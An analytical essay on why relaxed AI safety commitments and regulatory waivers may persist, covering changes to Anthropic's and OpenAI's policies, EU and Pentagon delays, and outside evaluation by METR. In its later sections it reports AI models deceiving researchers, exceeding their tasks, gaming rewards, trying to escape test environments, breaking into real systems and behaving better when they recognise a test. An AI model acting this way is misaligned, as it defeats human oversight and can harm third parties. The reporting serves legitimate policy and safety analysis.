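Most pandemic exemptions rested on a declared emergency, and many had an end date. By late 2026, companies and governments had also relaxed some AI safeguards, which are tests, limits, monitoring practices or release conditions meant to prevent harm from an AI system. Few of these relaxations rested on a declared emergency or had an end date. Developers set many AI safeguards themselves, so they can change them without asking a regulator.

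### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards as models' capabilities became more dangerous. The company would pause training or delay release if it became able to build a model before it could meet the required safeguards. Anthropic (2023) also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

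This first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. The company would do so only in consultation with governments and would explain its decision publicly as far as possible. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and a footnote added that it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

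Anthropic broadened the exemption in the policy's second version, in October 2024. Under the May 2025 text, it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall danger and to press the US government for regulation.

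The May 2025 version also narrowed a security standard. The standard already did not require Anthropic to stop employees working for a hostile state, and the new version extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the standard mainly guarded against large numbers of people misusing a model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft by one of a few employees. Anthropic put the standard into effect the same month, so it had relaxed the requirements shortly before it had to meet them, though it did not cite urgency.

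On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for AI that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even a major government could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to research better security, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It kept its existing protections against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons.

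The new policy also removed a lower threshold, meant to give earlier warning. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that it was becoming harder to be sure. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. The new policy came two weeks later and kept only the higher threshold, for dramatically faster AI progress.

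### Anthropic's reasons and the conditions for a pause

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. But Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen". It was preparing for an emergency it expected, whereas the health secretary could waive hospital rules only after two officials had declared an emergency.

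Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement:

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which did not prove that they were dangerous, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- Some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

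The change has no end date. The July 8, 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does commit the company to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it must match their protection.

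Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless rival. "Highly capable" also refers to the threshold for dramatically faster AI progress, which Anthropic has found hard to define. Under the July text, a model would not cross that threshold if AI tools greatly sped up research but other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic itself judges whether any of these conditions holds, though it says it remains free to pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

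In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They also report that some people lost trust in the company because it had let them believe the promise to pause was binding.

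Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old promise also gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could have triggered a costly delay. In place of that promise, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing itself with its rivals, its board and an outside trust must approve the report. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

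The dispute is about future models, because Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It is therefore hard to measure how much the change has reduced safety, since nobody can observe a pause that Anthropic might have made under the old policy.

### Clauses that depend on a rival's safeguards

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking. For "Critical" capability, it also requires them during development. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field.

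Before OpenAI lowers its safeguard requirements in response to another developer, it must rigorously confirm what that developer has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause setting these conditions attracted criticism when OpenAI published it.

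The public acknowledgement condition constrains OpenAI because outsiders would know that it had used the clause. The other two conditions are easiest to meet when the rival is most careless. If a rival has released a dangerous model with no safeguards, almost any safeguards are stronger, and a second poorly protected model may add little to the risk. The clause sets no time limit and does not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the rival improves.

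In the same update, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, the risk that people use its models to manipulate others, as one of the framework's main dangers. It argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that its other policies covered political manipulation. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research, and it did not base either decision on urgency.

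Google DeepMind reserved similar flexibility in the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

### Postponed duties and military waivers

The European Union has delayed binding rules for "high-risk" AI, which includes systems that screen job applicants. Its AI Act imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight on these systems. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline, moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

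The European Commission had proposed the delay partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were not ready, and partly to reduce the burden of regulation on business. The duties will apply automatically on the new dates unless the EU changes the law again.

The US military has a waiver much closer to the pandemic ones. Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, senior defence officials must review certain weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The original 2012 directive contained a similar power, so the waiver predates the recent race to develop AI.

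In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set up a board that could waive the department's own requirements when they slowed the adoption of AI, though not requirements set by Congress. The obstacles he wanted removed included testing and certification. He also told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. That instruction does not depend on an actual war, so it can stay in force indefinitely.

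A bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025 would let companies ask the White House science office to waive or modify federal rules that stood in the way of their AI products. The government could renew each two-year waiver up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The bill does not require an emergency, because Cruz intended the waivers to help American companies develop AI faster than Chinese companies.

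### Stricter safeguards at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI tightened several safeguards in 2026 despite the same competition. On August 7 it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model. The rating covers, among other things, models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. As its framework required, OpenAI slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

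OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes measures the company took shortly after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI stopped one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It also isolated risky work more strictly from the internet.

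OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of models that use tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring takes roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company said the tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

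OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but shelved the second model. On September 28 the company confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). During internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it was given, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

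OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is good evidence that a developer in a close race will sometimes hold back a finished model. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if more were at stake. The company already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it gave up an upgrade rather than its only advanced product. OpenAI also set the standard and judged for itself whether the model met it, and no law prevented it from releasing the model anyway.

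Some of these tighter safeguards are temporary too. The two-week pause ended as planned, and OpenAI can start its largest training run once it is satisfied with the evidence. Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its safeguards since February. In April 2026 it gave its outside trust the power to request independent reviews of its risk reports. In July it stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

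### Weakened promises more than emergency exemptions

The table sorts the main relaxations by type. The "weakened promise" type includes clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards later, even if it has not yet done so.

| Relaxation | Stated reason | End date or condition for restoring the safeguard | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause on rivals, April 2025 | A rival's unsafe release would limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve | None | Weakened promise |
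| OpenAI's removal of persuasion, April 2025 | Outside its definition of severe harm | None | Weakened promise |
| Anthropic's narrower insider standard, May 2025 | Insiders add little to the risks in question | None | Weakened promise |
| Google DeepMind's clause on rivals, September 2025 | Safeguards work only if the whole industry adopts them | None | Weakened promise |
| Anthropic's dropped pause, February 2026 | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | Partly returns if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close rivals are safe | Weakened promise |
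| EU duties for high-risk AI, July 2026 | Late standards and the burden on business | December 2027 and August 2028 | Postponed rule |
| US review of autonomous weapons | Urgent military need | Review still applies where nobody has waived it | Emergency exemption |
| Pentagon waiver board, January 2026 | Faster adoption of AI | Not tied to the end of any emergency | Waiver without a specific emergency |
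| Cruz's bill, September 2025 | Faster development of AI | Two years, renewable up to a total of ten | Proposed waiver |

Five of the nine relaxed safeguards were voluntary promises, and only the weapons review waiver clearly depends on an urgent need in a particular case. Competition was the stated reason for weakening three of the five promises. Even there, it may not have been decisive. Anthropic also believed that it could not meet some of its future requirements alone, so it might have weakened them even without rivals.

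## Which explanations would apply to relaxed AI safeguards

Nearly all of these relaxations are less than two years old, so it is too early to count how many will last. The table instead rates whether AI development meets the condition that each of the seven explanations depends on. "Strong" means that it clearly does, "weak" that it mostly does not, and "unknown" that public evidence is not enough to tell. A "strong" rating is only a prediction, since nobody has yet shown that any of these mechanisms kept an AI safeguard relaxed after the reason for relaxing it had gone.

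| Explanation | Condition it needs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Uneventful operation | Harm is so rare that a clean record means little, but developers rely on the record | Strong for rare disasters, weak for frequent incidents |
| Competition | A developer that restores a safeguard alone loses ground | Strong |
| Inspection capacity | Outsiders lack the staff, access or authority to check a restored safeguard | Strong |
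| Investment | Someone has spent money that pays off only while the safeguard stays relaxed | Strong for long pauses, unknown for limits on use |
| Lobbying | Organised beneficiaries can influence whoever decides | Weak for companies' own promises, strong for laws |
| Agency discretion | Whoever grants the exemption values that power for its own sake | Unknown |
| Forgetting | Staff or the public lose track of the old standard | Weak for the public, unknown for staff |

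### Clean records and visible incidents

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies face the same four pressures that preceded three well-documented disasters: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, a division of labour that keeps warnings from decision-makers, and oversight that loses its independence.

Challenger is their example of the first two. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partly melted down in 1979 after a valve stuck open, operators had long handled small faults informally, without reporting them. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after software reacting to faulty sensor data pushed their noses down. Boeing employees had done much of the safety certification that the Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to oversee.

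Barkett and colleagues see similar patterns in AI. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible trouble, people take this as confirmation that both the model and the tests are sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter standards next time. Companies also write, run and enforce their own tests, much as Boeing helped certify its own aircraft.

They concede that proof of normalization usually comes only after a disaster, and that everything they cite would also fit companies learning under difficult conditions. Three disasters can show how drift works, they acknowledge, but not how often it ends badly. They also grant that engineers could measure the damage to an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is an anomaly, and that AI developers are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a similar stage.

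They are most useful because they provide a partial test. A company that is learning should revise its safety policy in response to new safety information, while one that is normalizing deviance should revise it in response to competition. The changes described so far support both explanations. Companies cited rivals for three of the five weakened promises, but OpenAI tightened its safeguards in 2026 after a security incident or worrying test results. This rough count relies on the companies' stated reasons. A proper test would compare the dates of many revisions with the dates of rivals' releases and known incidents.

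Anthropic relies partly on its record. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes four arguments against the possibility that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment (roughly, harmful aims that their developers did not intend) that nobody has noticed. One is experience with earlier models, and the others concern how the company trained and tested its models. The company also acknowledges that models' abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they grow. If they did, earlier models would be as poor a guide to new ones as the shuttle's warm-weather launches were to a cold one.

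Unlike the shuttle, a model may also recognise a test and behave well because of it, which makes a clean test record weaker evidence of safety. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked real targets less often but also said more often that they were in a test.

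When harm was visible, developers tightened safeguards. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside firm's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In the UK institute's tests, which deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unapproved actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

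On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

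These responses fit the airline study, in which near misses improved safety when the danger was obvious. But a company has to notice a near miss before it can respond. In one July case, reported by Fortune and The Business Times, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

Testers are very unlikely to miss behaviour that occurs in a fifth of runs, but the incidents disclosed in July were much rarer. Anthropic found three in roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. That is about one in 47,000, so someone who ran 1,000 tests would have a 98% chance of seeing none.

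People can also explain away an incident they have noticed. NASA's booster manager blamed the worst O-ring damage on an inadequate leak test. Anthropic similarly told Congress in a letter that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later backed away from this claim. The letter appears in a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), however, also attributed the incidents to the models' recklessness and to motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet to fit their belief that it was simulated.

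### Rivals who would each rather not slow down alone

Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause mainly because it feared being the only company to slow down. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Two months later, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as it had the year before.

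In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a firm can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still have reason to continue while it expects its rivals to do so. It is harder to tell which game the developers are in. Anthropic says it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", which suggests that it would slow down if it were assured that the others would too. But a firm that planned to break such an agreement could say the same. Amodei also believes that Anthropic has much more influence on other companies' safety practices when it is at the frontier, which gives it a reason to stay ahead even if they slow down.

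Antitrust law may prevent the firms from agreeing at all. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

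Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could reassure companies about what regulators will tolerate, but it would not stop private customers from suing. A formal exemption might prevent those lawsuits, but it would itself relax a legal safeguard on grounds of urgency, and companies could misuse it to coordinate on prices.

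Anthropic has taken some costly safety steps despite competition. After the July incidents, it paused for several weeks some of its riskier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Amodei also points to the company's filters against biological weapons and its delay of a model called Mythos. Each of these measures was temporary or addressed a specific danger. Competition should matter most for an open-ended pause in a company's most advanced work, and Anthropic no longer promises such a pause.

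### Whether outsiders could check a restored safeguard

A company could restore a safeguard on paper without anyone outside knowing whether it worked. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, has come closest to finding out. On October 20, 2026, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low, but that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training worked.

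Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They reviewed only the internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the public version gave readers reason to trust that safeguard too much. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

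Anthropic has since given METR more access. On October 15, it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and that the company could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

Closer access let METR correct Anthropic's public account. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models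 of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but other outsiders still cannot check much of the reasoning behind them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

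In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, wants outside investigators to publish as much evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge it.

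Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them are too close socially to Anthropic's employees to pass an auditor's test of independence, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed social ties between its staff and AI companies. Its critical reviews are evidence that these ties have not made it compliant, but they do not give it the power to stop a release.

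The number of transcripts to review supports the point about staffing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, in which a first automated pass flagged 9.2 million. Six people, each reading one flagged transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 13 years to read them all. Anthropic had Claude read them instead, so the check on its models depended on one of them.

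By the spring of 2026, Anthropic also lacked the capacity to vet its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, as fast as it produced them. It froze changes to them for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use. In some cases, reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

The FDA lost some of its experienced inspectors, whereas outside evaluators of AI never had enough people or access. Their access is growing. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But Barkett and colleagues argue that expertise builds up mainly inside the companies, so the gap in expertise between companies and evaluators may widen even as evaluators hire.

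### What users and companies build on a weaker safeguard

A long pause would threaten large investments. Calvin's list includes Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, which Amodei considers ordinary business. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #192* that the company also filed in October to sell shares to the public. It may therefore soon have many more owners who want it to grow.

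Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer owns $50 billion worth of chips, which lose a quarter of their value in a year. Leaving them idle for six months would waste about $6 billion. A developer that paused only its training could still use the chips to serve customers, so its loss would be smaller at first. The loss would grow if competitors released better models and customers left.

Anthropic lets some partners use models with reduced safeguards against hacking, partly so that they can work on cyber defence. A security firm that reorganised its work around such a model would have reason to object if Anthropic restored the safeguards. But there are no public figures on how much these partners have invested, or on how much of their work would stop if it did.

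However, a software safeguard may cost little to switch back on. Within about a month of disclosing the July incidents, Anthropic built and deployed a classifier, a program that detects and blocks a model's attempts to escape its test environment. By comparison, a scrubber for one large coal unit cost roughly $300 million. A developer can also restore a filter for all customers at once, even if they have grown used to a model without it, though some may move to a rival.

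It is harder to undo what a model learns while its training safeguards are relaxed. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, a model still in training, had begun to game its rewards, and threw away three days of training to remove the habit. The company later deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its isolated test environment, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. Restoring the checks on training environments would protect the next model without repairing the one already trained.

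A developer that had already released such a model might therefore face a version of the investment problem. To address the fault, it would have to retrain or withdraw a product that customers relied on, and its income from that product would give it a reason to accept the fault instead.

### Whom the beneficiaries would have to lobby

Developers that weaken their own safety commitments do not have to lobby anyone to keep them weak. Customers and investors might press them to keep the weaker commitments, but Olson's and Stigler's theories explain little about a decision that the beneficiary makes alone. Lobbying matters more for laws such as the EU's postponed duties and the proposed US waivers, which depend on legislators.

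Anthropic's record in politics is mixed. It shared with Congress a draft bill that would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules. Mowshowitz thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. But Amodei says the company also played a key role in passing SB 53, a California law on advanced AI safety, and that it argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

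Anthropic's support for SB 53 is some evidence that it will accept a rule that also binds its competitors, unlike the chicken companies, which wanted a looser rule for everyone. The evidence is not conclusive, because complying may be easier for a large developer than for a small one. The draft bill could reflect a wish for either uniform rules or weaker ones.

Opponents of relaxed AI safeguards are better organised than Olson's 50 million customers. Advocacy groups, evaluators and former employees follow the AI companies closely, and any of them can publicise a weakened promise. They have much less influence over details that only the companies can see.

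### Discretion and memory inside the companies

The Energy Department is the closest historical parallel to a developer that waives its own rules. Amodei defends changes at Anthropic, including dropping its commitment to pause, as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that fixed promises suit a fast-changing technology badly. But a company that simply disliked limits on its choices would also ask for flexibility, so his argument is not enough to establish the motive.

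Anthropic gave METR access without keeping a veto over METR's risk analysis, which counts against the explanation that Anthropic simply wants autonomy. Secretary O'Leary's offer to accept outside regulation counted against the same explanation for her department, but the department withdrew the offer six years later. Anthropic's response when METR reaches a conclusion that would delay a valuable model would be better evidence.

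Anthropic has responded to milder criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Correcting a report is much easier than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would delay one.

Governments have their own interest in keeping the power to waive rules. The Pentagon's board for waiving obstacles to AI is less than a year old, so it is too soon to tell whether officials will defend its powers if competition with other countries eases.

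Forgetting seems unlikely to explain why the public would accept a weaker promise. Anthropic publishes dated versions of its policy, and Calvin was still citing its dropped commitments eight months after the change. It is less clear whether staff would forget. If a company doubled its workforce every year and nobody left, half of its employees would have arrived within the past year, and three-quarters within the past two. Most of them would know an older safeguard only from documents or colleagues.

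Experienced safety staff have also left. Barkett and colleagues cite the departures of Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders from OpenAI, and say that several accounts by departing researchers describe standards eroding as one release after another caused no visible harm. These accounts are valuable because outsiders seldom see such decisions, but people who leave in protest are more likely to speak publicly than those who stay because they think standards are improving. Neither group can show what newcomers believe.

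### A race with no agreed end

The health emergency behind the pandemic waivers ended on a known date, but no official can end a race between AI companies in several countries. AI developers also have no official date for restoring safeguards, whereas British ministers after the Second World War had one for restoring working practices, even if they could keep postponing it.

If the justification for relaxing a safeguard is that a rival is close behind, that condition may last indefinitely. The exemption would then never count as persisting past its emergency, even though people would bear the extra risk the whole time.

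Safeguards may also be much easier to lower than to restore. OpenAI can lower a safeguard if even one rival is careless, whereas Anthropic's commitment to match its rivals' protection applies only if all of them are careful. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival independently has an 80% chance of being careful. The chance that at least one is careless is then 36% with two rivals, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

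As more companies learn to build the most dangerous models, these conditions would increasingly favour weaker safeguards. Assuming that companies act independently is too pessimistic if they copy each other's good practices or if a law makes all of them more careful at once, but too optimistic if one company's carelessness persuades others to follow.

One developer might also gain such a clear lead that it could slow down without losing it, which is the case Anthropic's other commitment covers. The developers trailing it would have more reason than ever to hurry.

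### The argument that AI is different

The explanations in the table come mostly from cases where people relaxed an established rule. AI safeguards have little comparable history. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it had never paused under that promise, so there was no working practice to restore. The old thresholds may also have been badly chosen, because researchers had to set them before the models existed. If so, a company that replaces them may be correcting a guess, and returning to the 2023 text could make people less safe.

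Developers can also change course much faster than the owners of coal plants, because they release new models every few months and can reconsider their safeguards each time. Their systems keep detailed records, so they can look for near misses long after the event. By widening its search of old transcripts, Anthropic could check whether it had missed any incident as serious as the known ones. NASA could not do the same for flights it had not photographed properly.

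This is a good reason not to apply the history of O-rings or truck weights directly to AI. It makes forgetting a less likely explanation, and investment too where a developer can restore a filter without retraining the model. It weakens the competition explanation much less, because that requires only that a developer lose something by acting alone. Fast changes are also easy to reverse, and an outsider without access may not notice that a company has switched a safeguard off again.

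Detailed records help only if someone searches them. Anthropic began its investigation in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. The first search missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found the gap in August while gathering material for METR. One of the missed transcripts was from January and showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into a real system. Nobody at the company recognised what it contained for about seven months.
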